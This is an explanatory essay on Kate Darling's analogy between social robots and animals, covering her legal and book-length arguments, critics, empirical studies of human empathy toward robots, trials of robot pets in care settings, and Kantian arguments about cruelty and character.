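# Pets and working animals as a model for how to treat social robots

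## The proposal to treat social robots as we treat animals

A social robot is a physical robot designed to interact with people through social cues such as movement, sound, gaze or speech. Paro, a robotic baby seal that some nursing homes use as a therapeutic device, responds to touch and words, learns individual voices and acts out what look like moods. Other examples are Sony's AIBO, a robot dog from the 1990s, and Pleo, a toy dinosaur that went on sale in 2007. People grow attached to these machines, which raises the questions of how people ought to treat them and whether the law should regulate that treatment.

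One popular proposal is that people should understand their relations with robots, and perhaps regulate them, on the model of their relations with animals. Societies have lived for thousands of years with companion animals, kept mainly for company, and with working animals such as the plough ox, the carrier pigeon and the guide dog. The best-known advocate of this animal analogy is Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab who came to robots from law and economics. She proposed a narrow legal version in 2012 and a much wider one in 2021, and a reader can accept either without the other.

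The debate borrows terms from animal ethics. *Sentience* is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. A being has *moral status* when its interests count for its own sake, and not merely because somebody else cares about it. Many philosophers think that animals have moral status because they are sentient, but the two notions are distinct. Kantians, for example, base moral status on the capacity to act on reasons rather than on sentience.

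A man who beats his neighbour's dog breaches a *direct duty* if he owes it to the dog not to do so. If beating the dog is wrong only because the neighbour loses an animal she values, or because the man will grow rougher with his own children, he breaches an *indirect duty*, which concerns the dog but is owed to people. People can also have indirect duties concerning a vase, even though they owe nothing to the vase itself.

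*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human feelings, intentions or other traits to something that is not human. People do it to dogs, which have feelings, and to cars, which don't, so the fact that people anthropomorphize something doesn't show whether it has feelings.

### The 2012 paper: protection on the model of anti-cruelty law

Under existing law, a robot is by default property. If a stranger smashes someone's AIBO, he wrongs the owner, who can claim its cost, but an owner who smashes his own AIBO wrongs nobody, just as if it were a toaster. Animals are mostly property too, but the law forbids even their owners to mistreat them, whether they are a farmer's chickens or a pet owner's dog.

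Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, asked whether robots might come in for the same addition. She wrote the paper for the We Robot conference in Miami, and it reappeared in 2016 in the collection *Robot Law*. Her question was whether people's tendency to project emotions onto objects could lead to limited legal protection for robotic companions, along the lines of the laws against animal abuse. She set aside the thinking and feeling robots of science fiction. In a longer abstract, which barnoldlaw's *Silicon Rights* (2012) reproduces, she called legal debate about those premature. Her concern was with machines that anyone could already buy. Darling (2012) also wrote the argument up for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* under the same title, and it runs roughly as follows:

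1. People project feelings and intentions onto social robots, even when they know exactly how the machines work.
2. People want to protect the things they relate to.
3. Laws against animal abuse follow this wish more closely than they follow any biological criterion.
4. So, if people come to relate to social robots much as they relate to pets, society may one day want to protect the robots too, whatever the robots' capacities.

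The third step carries most of the weight. Darling's evidence is that Americans have banned the slaughter of horses for meat, although no biological difference between a horse and a cow would justify it, and that early campaigns to save the whales interested very few people until recordings of whale song reached the public. She also suspects that many people who hate to see a kitten held by the tail are reacting to their own discomfort at the sight as much as to the kitten's pain. (She does not expect this view to please a crowd.)

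These cases show that people distinguish between animals on the basis of sentiment rather than biology. It is less clear that sentiment alone is enough to justify protection. Horses, cows, whales and kittens can all suffer, so legislators and campaigners were choosing among creatures that already had some claim to protection. A law that protected something everyone agrees feels nothing, because people are fond of it, would need a different precedent.

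Darling's conclusion is also a forecast that society will want a law protecting social robots, which is not in itself a reason to pass one. Darling raises this objection herself, noting that someone could accept that anti-cruelty laws follow popular feeling and still think laws ought to rest on morally consistent criteria. Someone who finds it arbitrary to spare horses and eat cows is unlikely to want the same arbitrariness extended to toy dinosaurs. In the longer abstract, Darling calls her analysis descriptive and offers it as a basis for discussing what the law ought to be.

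Darling's second argument does give a reason. Parents who stop a toddler from kicking a robot pet want to protect an expensive toy, but they also want to keep the child from learning behavior that would harm a cat or another child. Darling extends the point to adults by citing Kant, who held that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane themselves. According to this character argument, cruelty to a non-human is wrong because it makes a person treat other people worse. The resulting duty is indirect, and it would hold even if the robot felt nothing.

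Darling was cautious about turning any of this into law. Lawmakers would have to define a social robot, and she suggested a definition that required a body, some autonomous behaviour, and a design specifically for social interaction. She acknowledged that this would exclude military robots that soldiers become attached to even though they were not designed for social interaction, and that it might be too broad in other cases. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as mistreatment. Protection would limit what owners may do with their own property, which could distort the market and discourage investment in research. She concluded that the question of whether to legislate was "by no means simple".

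### The 2021 book: animals in place of humans

Darling's *The New Breed* (2022, first published in 2021) addresses the much larger question of what people should compare robots with. The usual answer, which she traces largely to Western science fiction, is humans. Darling thinks this comparison confuses people about what machines can do, exaggerates the fear of losing work, creates strange puzzles about who is responsible when a robot does harm, and causes moral panic about people who love their robots. Her main complaint is that it leads to "a false determinism". She argues that people who take it for granted that robots will replace workers and friends stop noticing that somebody chooses how to design the machines and organise the workplaces and institutions around them.

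Darling thinks animals are a better comparison because, like robots, they can sense, decide, act and learn, and they perceive the world differently from humans. People put animals to work because of that difference. Her opening example is the honeyguide, a southern African bird that leads Yao villagers to beehives. The bird is far better than the villagers at finding hives, which are often high in the trees, but it cannot open them. The villagers take the honey, the bird eats the wax and grubs, and neither replaces the other. Darling wants engineers and employers to similarly think of robots as a supplement to human skill.

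She reasons similarly about affection. She told Selinger (2021), in *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, that when dogs began to count as members of the American family, some psychologists wrongly worried that devotion to pets would spoil people's capacity for warm relations with each other. In an interview with Kozlov, in *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, she said that nobody fears for an uncle's human friendships when he gets a dog. Likewise, a robot in a nursing home can soothe people as a therapy animal does where live animals cannot go, though she admits that it cannot do the work of a nurse.

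The animal comparison is a good argument against the claim that robots will inevitably replace human workers, since a single long-standing counterexample is enough, and people have worked beside autonomous, sometimes unpredictable animals for millennia. It does less to show that replacement is unlikely. No breeder could turn an ox into a farmer, but engineers can try to narrow the gap between a robot's skills and a person's, and an employer may well want them to. Darling knows this, and she named Amazon's warehouses and Uber to Kozlov as cases in which companies are trying to replace people through automation. The comparison therefore suggests more ways a company might use robots, but doesn't show which it will choose. Darling herself claims little more for it, describing it as a thought exercise that lets people imagine a different kind of agent.

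She also says the comparison has limits, because animals are alive and can feel, whereas robots "suffer no differently than a kitchen blender". Their abilities differ too. A dog can learn to fetch a ball but not to vacuum a floor, though she judged in 2021 that animals cope with unexpected situations more easily than any machine. She told Kozlov that robots are not exactly like animals but offer a new kind of supplementary relationship.

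The last part of the book returns to legal protection. Darling now uses the history of animal protection mainly to predict how a movement for robot rights would go. People treat most animals as tools and products and make companions of a few, and she expects them to sort robots the same way. She told Kozlov that people might care more about a fluffy robot seal than about a living slug. When Selinger asked whether arbitrary triggers such as cuteness would decide which robots the law protects, she said yes, but added that she was not calling this the best path. In 2012 this sentiment had looked like a possible ground for protecting robots, but by 2021 she saw it as a habit that she hoped people would examine.

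### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers generally liked the comparison with animals more than some of the arguments for it. Marinetto (2021), reviewing *The New Breed* for *Times Higher Education*, judged the animal analogy intellectually sturdier and ethically better grounded than the comparison with humans, and valued it as a way to counter moral panic about jobs and companions. He found the turn to robot welfare in the last third of the book curious but important. Turnbull (2022), reviewing the book for a Canadian law journal, liked that the idea lets people place robots between existing categories instead of casting them as substitutes for humans. Ings (2021), in *The best books of 2021*, stressed Darling's reminder that robots, unlike animals, are designed by people, who could use them to exploit our better nature.

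Publishers Weekly called *The New Breed* (2021) "upbeat if inconsistent" and given to tangents, but recommended it as a primer. Cibralic (2022), writing in a philosophy journal, found the book's arguments stimulating and worth debating but not always persuasive.

In an essay on *The New Breed*, Grommé, Odendaal and ten Berge (2023), three scholars at Erasmus University Rotterdam, accept that the analogy raises new questions and can help with designing a future with robots, but they list three limits. They doubt that anyone should want to reproduce our relationship with animals, with its inconsistent ethics. They also find that the analogy does not offer new ways for people to care for each other, for animals and for technology. Finally, they note that Darling relies on cross-cultural comparisons in which people have always and everywhere related to animals in fundamentally similar ways.

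The first of these limits is the serious one. It is an obstacle for anyone who wants to use our treatment of animals as a model, since "do as we do with animals" could mean treating robots like lapdogs or like battery hens. It does not weaken Darling's forecast, because a society can easily repeat a bad pattern, and she agrees that this pattern is poor. Darling's own remarks give some support to the third limit. She told Kozlov that Western societies draw a hard line between living and non-living things, while Japanese culture, with its Shinto inheritance, separates them less strictly. If so, a rule based on how people feel about robots may not suit every culture.

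### How the analogy works as an argument

Arguments from analogy share a simple form, and it helps to set it out:

1. Animals have features A, B and C.
2. Social robots have A, B and C as well.
3. Animals also have a further feature, D.
4. So social robots probably have D too.

D may be a fact ("people who mistreat them go on to mistreat people") or a norm ("their owners should answer for the harm they do"). Either way, the conclusion does not necessarily follow. The argument's strength depends on whether A, B and C are relevant to D, and on whether some difference between animals and robots affects D. The number of shared features matters little. Paro and a live seal pup have the same shape, the same sort of fur and the same dark eyes, but these similarities don't make it more likely that Paro needs to eat.

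People who compare robots to animals usually point out that both are *other* than human, that people become attached to them and can train them, and that both can help or harm. This list comes from a University of Bergen summary of a paper by Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who accept these similarities but reject the analogy on the ground that animals suffer and robots do not. Another difficulty is that animals vary widely. In *Are robots like animals?* (2019), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher asks whether the robot is supposed to resemble a sea slug or a chimpanzee, and points out that people disagree about how to treat animals. The third premise is therefore too vague to assess until someone specifies the animal and the treatment. Most writers have pets and domesticated animals in mind, which is reasonable, since people have social relationships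 with these animals and rely on them for work.

Danaher, following Johnson and Verdicchio, separates three uses of the comparison. The difference over suffering does not bear on all of them equally.

The most discussed use of the animal analogy is to argue that people ought not to abuse robots, for the robots' own protection. The obvious reason not to abuse animals is that they are sentient, and Darling explicitly denies that robots are. But people become attached to both animals and robots, and both can react to rough handling in ways that look like pain. Anyone who uses the analogy to argue for protecting robots must therefore show that a duty can be based on this attachment, or on how the abuse affects the abuser. Otherwise, they must dispute the claim that robots cannot feel.

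Other writers use the analogy to settle who is responsible when a robot causes harm. Animals and robots both act without step-by-step commands and sometimes do things nobody expected, so these writers apply the same rule to both: the human in charge answers for the damage. Darling told Selinger that holding a runaway robot responsible would be as absurd as blaming a tiger that a zookeeper had negligently let out of its cage. This argument doesn't seem to depend on whether robots feel pain, so a critic could accept it and still reject the idea of protecting robots.

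The analogy's remaining use is to predict how the treatment of robots will affect the treatment of people. The comparison is weakest on this empirical question because its premise about animals is in doubt. Darling told Kozlov that less empathic people are more likely to abuse animals, but that nobody knows whether abusing animals makes people less empathic. If the effect is unproven for animals, there is no finding yet to apply to robots. Danaher thinks that even a firm finding about animals would not settle the question, since cruelty to robots may be different and needs its own evidence. He also thinks the analogy with animals is probably superfluous here, because the long debate over violent video games would be just as useful a comparison.

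## How people respond to robots that behave like animals

Darling's case for protecting robots starts from the claim that people respond to some machines much as they respond to animals, while knowing that the machines feel nothing. Psychologists and roboticists have tested parts of this claim in experiments, interviews and at least one conference workshop. There is good evidence that people hesitate to hurt such robots and grow fond of them. There is much less evidence on whether people respond to them as they would to an animal, because few of the studies included an animal.

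### How a machine comes to seem alive

In a talk that Zuckerman wrote up in *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, Darling suggested three reasons why people bond with robots. Robots are physical objects, and people bond more strongly with those than with things on a screen. Robots also seem to act on their own. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, crosses the floor without instructions, and owners tend to name it and feel bad when it gets stuck in the curtains. Finally, designers can give robots expressions that people associate with moods and feelings.

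Sony's robot dog AIBO has six programmed "emotions", according to the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). It displays them by wagging its tail, changing the colour and shape of its eyes, barking, whining and growling. Makers of robot pets also program them to sulk, or to demand attention when their owners neglect them. People read such signals in a dog without reasoning about them, and they seem to do the same with a machine. In *Why Do We Feel Empathy for Robots?*, Thorbecke (2026) describes a robot dog on a metal chain at an art exhibit in Tokyo. It lunged at her until it had tangled itself in the links, and she describes it as trapped by its own struggle. Beside it lay a second, motionless robot that reminded her of a dead friend.

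According to the Computers as Social Actors theory, people apply social rules such as politeness and reciprocity to machines that give off social cues. Researchers disagree about whether people do this automatically or by deliberately imagining human qualities in the machine. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a proposal by Lombard and Xu that people respond intuitively to strong, lifelike cues but have to do the imagining themselves when the cues are weak. On either account, a person can treat a robot as alive without believing that it is.

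### Asking people to hurt a robot

In her best-known demonstration, at the LIFT conference, Darling gave participants Pleo dinosaurs, let them spend time with the toys, and then asked them to torture and "kill" the robots. According to Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013), people found this surprisingly difficult and killed only one Pleo. Zuckerman, who describes the participants as legal scholars, adds that there were six robots and that the group destroyed the one only under a threat that all six would be destroyed.

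The workshop is vivid but weak evidence, because neither account gives the number of participants and Darling had no comparison group. People who hesitate to smash a robot dinosaur in front of colleagues may pity it, but they may also not want to break an expensive toy or look brutal. After Darling's talk, Andy Sellars of the Digital Media Law Project asked whether people would behave differently with stuffed animals. Darling replied that children, at least, distinguish between robots and stuffed animals.

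An experiment with AIBO gives her some support. *Robotic pets in the lives of preschool children* (2006) describes individual sessions in which 80 children, aged roughly three to six, interacted with both AIBO and a stuffed dog. The children mistreated the stuffed dog more often. They were warier of AIBO and tried more often to get it to respond to them. But when the researchers asked for their judgments and explanations, the children reasoned about the two toys in similar ways. Some of the difference in behaviour may have been caution towards an unfamiliar moving object.

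Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) ran a more controlled test with adults, reported in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*. They recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and asked each to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that participants saw as very like an insect. The experimenter then handed the participant a mallet and said to strike the toy. Some participants had watched it scuttle about, and others had seen it lying still. Some had also read a story about it. One version called the toy Frank and described him as friendly, easily distracted and excited since playing with some other bugs. The other called it "this object" and said it had been around the lab for months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since.

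The researchers timed the delay between the instruction and the blow, and counted a refusal as one second more than the longest delay. People who had read no story waited 3.53 seconds on average, those who had read about Frank 5.44 seconds, and those who had read about the nameless object 6.06 seconds. The effect of both stories was barely significant (the p-values were a little under 0.05 on a one-tailed test). Movement made no significant difference, with averages of 4.84 seconds for a moving toy and 5.13 for a still one. The stories had the most effect when the toy lay still, raising the delay from 2.58 to 6.45 seconds.

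This result is awkward for the view that people respond to robots because robots move like animals. Darling and colleagues offer two explanations. Some participants disliked insects, so the scuttling may have repelled them, and the toy's simple movements may have disappointed people because the story had led them to expect more. With only 16 to 18 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of movement. The story did have an effect, though, and people can attach a history to an object that does nothing at all. Pets, unlike most herd animals, also have individual histories, so the finding fits Darling's expectation that people will sort robots into favourites and tools.

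Christoph Bartneck and colleagues had earlier found that people hesitated longer to switch off a robot that seemed intelligent, but this may have been because an intelligent robot looks more valuable. Darling and colleagues therefore gave their participants a standard empathy questionnaire. Those who scored high on empathic concern, a tendency to feel compassion for others, waited 6.39 seconds before hitting the toy, against 3.55 for the rest. This suggests that feeling for the toy played some part in the delay. However, the participants filled in the questionnaire after the experiment. The researchers assume that this made no difference, but people who had just hesitated to hit the toy might well have described themselves as more compassionate.

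In an interview with Lalji (2015), *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, Darling said that highly empathic people responded very strongly once the object had a name and a backstory. The effect in the paper was only a few seconds' delay before people struck the object. The name did not seem to matter, since the nameless object's story worked at least as well as Frank's. A delay that short does not show that people want a law to protect the toy.

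### Children with robot dogs and living dogs

AIBO imitates a dog, so researchers can compare it directly with a live one. In *Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs*, Melson, Kahn and colleagues observed 72 children between 7 and 15 years old with AIBO and a live Australian Shepherd, and questioned them about both. More of the children attributed sociality, a moral sense and what the researchers call physical essences to the live dog than to AIBO. But nearly half of them petted the robot gently at least once, despite its metallic surface, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. They were also no more likely to say it was okay to hit the robot than to hit the real dog. Older children tended to see AIBO as less real.

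Melson and colleagues suggest that such children may be forming a new category, neither artifact nor living being. The answers about hitting may have a simpler explanation. Children learn early not to hit other people's expensive things, and a child can apply that rule to AIBO without supposing that it minds. Finding no difference among 72 children also does not prove that there is none.

Younger children seem to respond to the kind of animal a robot imitates. Faunalytics' *Preschoolers’ Interactions With Robots, Insects And A Dog* summarises a study in which preschoolers met robotic dogs, insects and a real dog. The children mostly made biological remarks and used psychological terms only for the real dog and the robot dog. Ribi and colleagues found that children aged three to six approached the robot dog AIBO more often than they approached a live dog, although more of them refused contact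 with AIBO (30.5 per cent, against 18.2 per cent for the live dog).

### Soldiers and bomb-disposal robots

Bomb-disposal robots are a good test of how far attachment depends on a cute design, because nobody designed them to be lovable. Julie Carpenter of the University of Washington interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists, 22 men and one woman. The Christian Science Monitor reported that they named their robots after wives and girlfriends and felt a loss when one did not come back to base. In Business Insider's *Some Soldiers Are So Attached To Their Battle Robots They Hold Funerals*, Carpenter said the soldiers were first angry at losing an important tool, but might then add "poor little guy" or mention a funeral.

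These soldiers nevertheless told Carpenter that the chance of losing a robot did not affect their decision to send it into danger. Their answers are evidence against one step in Darling's 2012 argument, the claim that people want to protect the things they relate to. The soldiers related to their robots and sent them into minefields anyway, presumably because the alternative was to send a person. People may protect the things they are attached to only when doing so requires little sacrifice. The interviews are too few to represent the whole military, and they record only what soldiers said about their decisions.

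By contrast, Darling describes a mine-clearing robot, shaped like a stick insect, that lost one of its six legs each time it set off a mine. The colonel in charge stopped the exercise when the robot was down to its last two or three legs, because he found it "inhumane". However, this was only a test, so he could stop it without serious consequences.

### Yang and colleagues: three videos of abuse

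The most recent experiment on protective reactions compared robots of different shapes. Yang and colleagues recruited 201 people, with an average age of about 44, through the online platform Prolific and randomly showed each person one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In the first, a person breaks the legs of a six-legged robot called Spider, one by one. In the second, people kick and push a two-legged robot called Two-Foot, which keeps falling over. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a robot that Yang and colleagues call Unitree and describe as fully humanoid.

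Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that nearly human figures are supposed to cause, would also suppress sympathy. While the participants watched, software analysed their facial expressions through their webcams. Afterwards the participants rated the robot and their own feelings, and wrote about whether the treatment was acceptable and whether robots should have protection.

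| | Spider | Two-Foot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the robot seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Self-reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Self-reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief facial expressions of anger | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Viewers of Two-Foot and Unitree reported about the same anger, and clearly more than viewers of Spider. The type of robot accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in anger, so people watching the same video differed a good deal. Guilt followed a similar pattern. The paper's text describes the gap in guilt between Unitree and Spider as significant, but it falls short of the usual threshold.

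Only Two-Foot raised facial anger, and it also gave viewers the strongest spine-tingling sensations. Yang and colleagues emphasize the anger result and conclude that uncanniness heightens the protective impulse instead of dampening it. The evidence for this is slight. Even for Two-Foot, the software counted less than half an expression per viewer, and the spread across the whole sample (mean 0.16, standard deviation 0.89) suggests that a few expressive people produced most of the total. Two-Foot and Unitree did not differ significantly on the separate eeriness scale.

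The written answers are perhaps more informative. Many viewers of Spider discussed it as engineering, or said that property law already covers robots. Some felt sorry for it but called the feeling irrational. Viewers of Two-Foot tended to see bullying, and several focused on the people in the video. One thought that someone who wants to treat a robot badly would probably want to treat people badly too. Viewers of Unitree were the most divided. Some compared the scene to the torture of an animal and wanted legal protection, while another asked whether a toaster should be protected too.

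The study has serious limits as evidence about the effect of a robot's shape. The abuse differed from video to video, so we can't tell whether people were angrier about Two-Foot because it walks on two legs or because kicking someone over looks more like an assault than pulling a leg off a machine. The study also had no video of an undisturbed robot. An earlier study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues, which Darling and colleagues describe, did include one, and its "torture" video raised arousal and negative feelings by comparison.

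The most important gap for the animal analogy is that Yang and colleagues showed viewers no living animal. They also describe Unitree inconsistently. They introduce it as a humanoid with an expressive face, but call it animal-like and four-legged when discussing the written answers. The name does not settle the question, since the chained robot dogs that Thorbecke saw in Tokyo came from a company called Unitree. Two of the quoted viewers mention a machine that resembles a human, which suggests that the first description is right. If so, the spider was the only robot in the study modelled on an animal, and it aroused the least anger. People may respond to real spiders in the same way, since they tend to feel little tenderness towards them, but testing this would require a comparison with a real spider.

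### What a pet demands and a robot does not

People name their robots, look after them and sometimes mourn them, as they do with pets. Selinger shows his students videos of Japanese owners in anguish at funerals for their AIBOs. However, the attachment may form differently than it does with pets and may not last as long.

Sparrow thinks that pets engage their owners by making demands on them. A dog's owner arranges the day around feeding and walking it, takes it to the vet and puts up with its misbehaviour, and in time stories about that misbehaviour become a measure of affection. A robot pet doesn't soil the carpet, and its owner can put it on standby before going on holiday. Sparrow suspects that these conveniences remove much of what makes a pet absorbing. Manufacturers can program in some misbehaviour, but the more demanding they make the robot, the less convenient it becomes. In a footnote,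 he doubts whether any robot pet then on sale could hold a person's interest for long.

The AIBO funerals show that some owners stayed attached, but not how many lost interest after a month. The experiments cannot show this either, because Yang's viewers watched for 35 seconds and the people with the mallet came for a single session. The soldiers used their robots daily and relied on them for their safety, so their bond with the robots may be more like one with a working animal than one with a pet.

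### Sparrow's objection: the benefits depend on a mistake

Sparrow's objection to giving robot dogs to lonely old people is deeper, and would remain even if the robots held people's interest for decades. He accepts that real pets do such people good, partly by getting them out of the house and giving them something to talk about with others. But he thinks a pet's main value lies in the relationship. A dog can share a walk with its owner because the dog experiences the walk too, and it can be loyal or affectionate in return. A robot experiences nothing, so it cannot provide this kind of companionship.

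Sparrow argues that an owner who loves a robot as she would love a dog must believe, at some level, that it loves her back. He calls this a sentimental delusion, and thinks people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately. He considers the owner's failure minor, but is more critical of designers and sellers who intend people to form such attachments or can foresee that they will. He compares the robot to a virtual reality machine that convinces a bedridden grandmother that she is out dancing. She might be delighted, but most people would still think her family had failed her. Sparrow does not object to a robot dog as a toy that entertains people the way a television does, and he says his argument would no longer apply if a robot acquired a real personality.

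It is disputed whether affection for a robot pet involves a false belief about it. Most owners would say they know the robot is a machine. Sparrow replies that if they really love it as they would love a pet, the mistake must be subconscious. This claim is hard to test, since nothing an owner says could count against it. Alternatively, people may knowingly play along, as they do when they cry over a character in a novel. The questionnaire in the mallet experiment measured the tendency to identify with fictional characters. People who scored high hesitated about a second longer, but the difference was not significant. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that people treat robots as fiction, though it hardly refutes it.

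Some users really do mistake the robot for a living animal. Darling herself said in the talk that children and old people may have difficulty telling living things from lifelike ones. A person with advanced dementia who takes Paro for a seal can hardly be failing in a duty to see the world accurately, so in that case Sparrow's complaint applies only to the people who give her the robot.

### Darling's reply

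Darling replies that robots supplement other relationships and can soothe people where animal therapy is not possible. She told Selinger that a robot is "better than nothing" for an isolated person. Paro fits this role, as its designers worked from the principles of animal-assisted therapy, according to *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*.

The history of pets suggests that a new relationship need not diminish old ones. It is a weaker answer to Sparrow's complaint that a robot has no affection to give, because dogs do. Sparrow himself compares a robot with a dog and favors the dog.

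The argument that a robot is better than nothing also assumes that residents can't have contact with real animals. *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* explains that most residential aged care facilities in Australia do not permit pets, and that animal visits raise concerns about infection and the animals' welfare. These reasons are sensible, but they are partly a matter of policy, which can change. Some care professionals in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* said that more nursing homes were becoming willing to admit animals, and one manager wanted to see much more use of therapy dogs before considering something like Paro.

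Darling would rather discuss specific harms than whether attachment to robots is wrong in itself. She suggests asking, for instance, whether a company could use an AIBO to take advantage of her elderly uncle. Her friend Woody Hartzog imagines a robot vacuum cleaner that coughs and tells the family it will die unless they buy an upgrade. A pet owner may also spend a lot at the vet, but no company designed the dog's whimper to make them spend it.

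### Trials of robot pets against living animals

Trials can test Darling's claim that robots can stand in for therapy animals. In a 2008 study by Banks and colleagues, some care-home residents had visits from a dog, some from AIBO and some from neither. *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing of residents in care homes?*, a review, reports that the dog's visits reduced loneliness compared with usual care, and that there was no difference between the dog and the robot. Another review, *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents in care homes?*, combines the AIBO result with a trial of Paro. Each trial found a significant reduction in loneliness, but the combined estimate was a drop of 0.51 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −1.24 to 0.22, which includes zero.

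*Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* reports that, in a New Zealand trial by Robinson and colleagues, residents touched and talked to Paro more than they did the home's own dog. They may have paid Paro more attention only because it was new.

The results for people with dementia are less encouraging, for both robots and dogs. *Effectiveness of Robot Interventions for Cognitive and Psychological Outcomes among Older Adults* describes a Spanish trial in which nursing-home residents had two sessions a week for three months with Paro (42 people), a dog (36) or standard care (32). *Social robots in advanced dementia* reports that quality of life fell in the robot group compared with conventional therapy, and that hallucinations and irritability rose with both the robot and the dog. Disturbed behaviour at night decreased with the robot and increased with the dog. The researchers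 measured many outcomes in fairly small groups, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

A more recent review, *Animal-Assisted Therapy in Dementia*, describes a study by Schuurmans and colleagues that used visits from the handler alone as a control. Both the dog and the robot increased residents' engagement compared with these visits, and the dog led to more social interaction than the robot. These results are roughly what Darling would predict.

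Real dogs again did better than robot dogs on some measures in a trial with 65 children who had autism or Down syndrome. Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025), in *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted therapy*, gave 24 of the children five weekly sessions with a therapy dog and 21 the same programme with a robot dog, while 20 waited. Parents rated the children's social and emotional skills before and after. The real-dog group improved significantly more than both other groups in emotional attunement and in regulating their emotions. The groups did not differ significantly on the other four measures, which included social confidence and social motivation. Most of the children who improved least, or got worse, were in the robot group.

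Van Der Steen and colleagues did not randomly assign children to the robot, despite the paper's title. They recruited that group separately and later, for logistical reasons. The robot was a CHiP, a 30-centimetre toy that can chase a ball, dance and bark, but could not practise the command to wait and stay. The parents knew which treatment their child was getting, and parents who expect a lot from a dog may see more improvement. The children with real dogs saw licensed therapists near their homes who had worked with dogs for years, while those with the robot travelled to the university, where the first author ran the sessions herself. Some of the dogs' advantage may therefore have come from their handlers.

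## The argument that cruelty damages the person who is cruel

People's reluctance to hurt a robot does not show that hurting one is wrong. Darling's best reason for thinking it wrong is the argument that cruelty damages the character of the person who is cruel. Philosophers and theologians developed this argument long before robots existed, to explain why it is wrong to torment animals, which they believed had no moral claims of their own. It therefore appeals to anyone who thinks robots feel nothing but still dislikes seeing people abuse them.

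One case helps to compare the versions of the argument. A man buys a robot dog that yelps and cowers when kicked. He kicks it most evenings, alone at home. He knows that it is a machine and feels nothing, and he has no family or visitors whom the kicking might upset.

### Aquinas and Locke

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas held that people may use and kill animals for their own needs, so he had to explain why the Bible forbids some kinds of harshness towards them, such as taking a mother bird together with her young. One explanation he suggested in the *Summa contra Gentiles* was that these rules keep people from cruelty to one another, since someone who is cruel to animals may become cruel to human beings.

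In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas explained how the way people treat animals could affect the way they treat each other. The suffering of others arouses pity, and because animals feel pain, they can arouse it too. A person who is used to pitying animals will more readily pity people. A robot dog that yelps when its owner kicks it is not suffering, so on this account the owner has nothing to pity. Aquinas could object to the kicking only if the yelp arouses pity anyway, a possibility he had no reason to consider.

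In *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693), John Locke observed that children often torment young birds and butterflies with apparent pleasure. He wanted parents to watch for this and correct it, because he thought the habit of tormenting and killing animals would gradually harden children's minds towards people. As evidence, he mentioned the English practice of keeping butchers off juries in capital cases. He also praised a mother who let her daughters keep dogs, squirrels and birds on condition that they looked after them well.

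Locke's concern extends beyond creatures that feel. He wanted children to learn not to spoil or destroy anything without a good purpose, and he counted pointless spoiling as a kind of delight in mischief. He thought it worse to take pleasure in hurting something that can feel pain. He would take a robot dog away from a child who kicked it for fun. The grown man is guilty at most of pointless spoiling, and his character has already formed, so Locke's argument gives less reason to worry about him.

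### Kant's old dog

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known version of the argument. Because he based moral status on reason, he concluded that people have no direct duties to animals, even though animals can feel.

In the *Lectures on Ethics*, which survive as students' notes from the 1770s and 1780s, Kant considers a dog that has served its master long and faithfully and can no longer work. He argues that the dog's service resembles human merit, so the master ought to reward it and look after the dog until it dies. A master who has the dog shot because it no longer earns its keep breaches no duty to the dog, which cannot judge, but he damages the kindness and humanity in himself that he ought to show to other people. Kant held that a man who is hard on animals becomes hard on people as well, and pointed to William Hogarth's engravings of a boy who progresses from tormenting animals to murder.

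The master who shoots his dog in this example need not cause any pain, since a good shot kills at once. His fault is closer to ingratitude than to torture. Kant wants him to respond to the likeness between the dog's service and a human servant's, which can matter even though the dog has no claim to a reward. Kant thought animals resemble people because their behaviour has a similar source. A robot's yelp copies the sound of a dog without sharing that source, so it is doubtful that Kant would have extended the argument to robots.

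In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) Kant distinguished a duty *to* a being from a duty *with regard to* it. A person who feels bound to treat an old horse kindly does have a duty with regard to the horse, but he owes it to himself, not to the horse. Kant argued that cruelty dulls a person's sympathy for animals' suffering, and so weakens a disposition that helps people behave morally towards each other. He allowed people to kill animals quickly and painlessly and to work them within their strength, but condemned agonising experiments done out of mere curiosity when there was another way to reach the same result.

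Just before this passage, Kant makes a point that bears more directly on machines. He writes that people also have a duty to themselves not to destroy beautiful things in inanimate nature, such as crystals, for no reason, because doing so weakens a disposition to love something apart from its use. He therefore did not think a thing must feel in order for people to have duties with regard to it. His reason for not wrecking crystals differs from his reason for not tormenting animals, and a robot dog fits neither perfectly, since it does not suffer and is not part of nature. On the Kantian view, the man with the robot dog wrongs himself if the kicking dulls his sympathy, but Kant cannot establish from first principles whether it does.

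### The premises

The argument combines claims about how people work with a claim about what they ought to do. Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. *Fact:* Animals in pain react much as people do, and the same sympathy responds to both.
2. *Fact:* People who repeatedly act against this sympathy weaken it.
3. *Fact:* People whose sympathy is weaker are more likely to treat other people badly.
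4. *Moral claim:* People ought to avoid making themselves more likely to treat other people badly.
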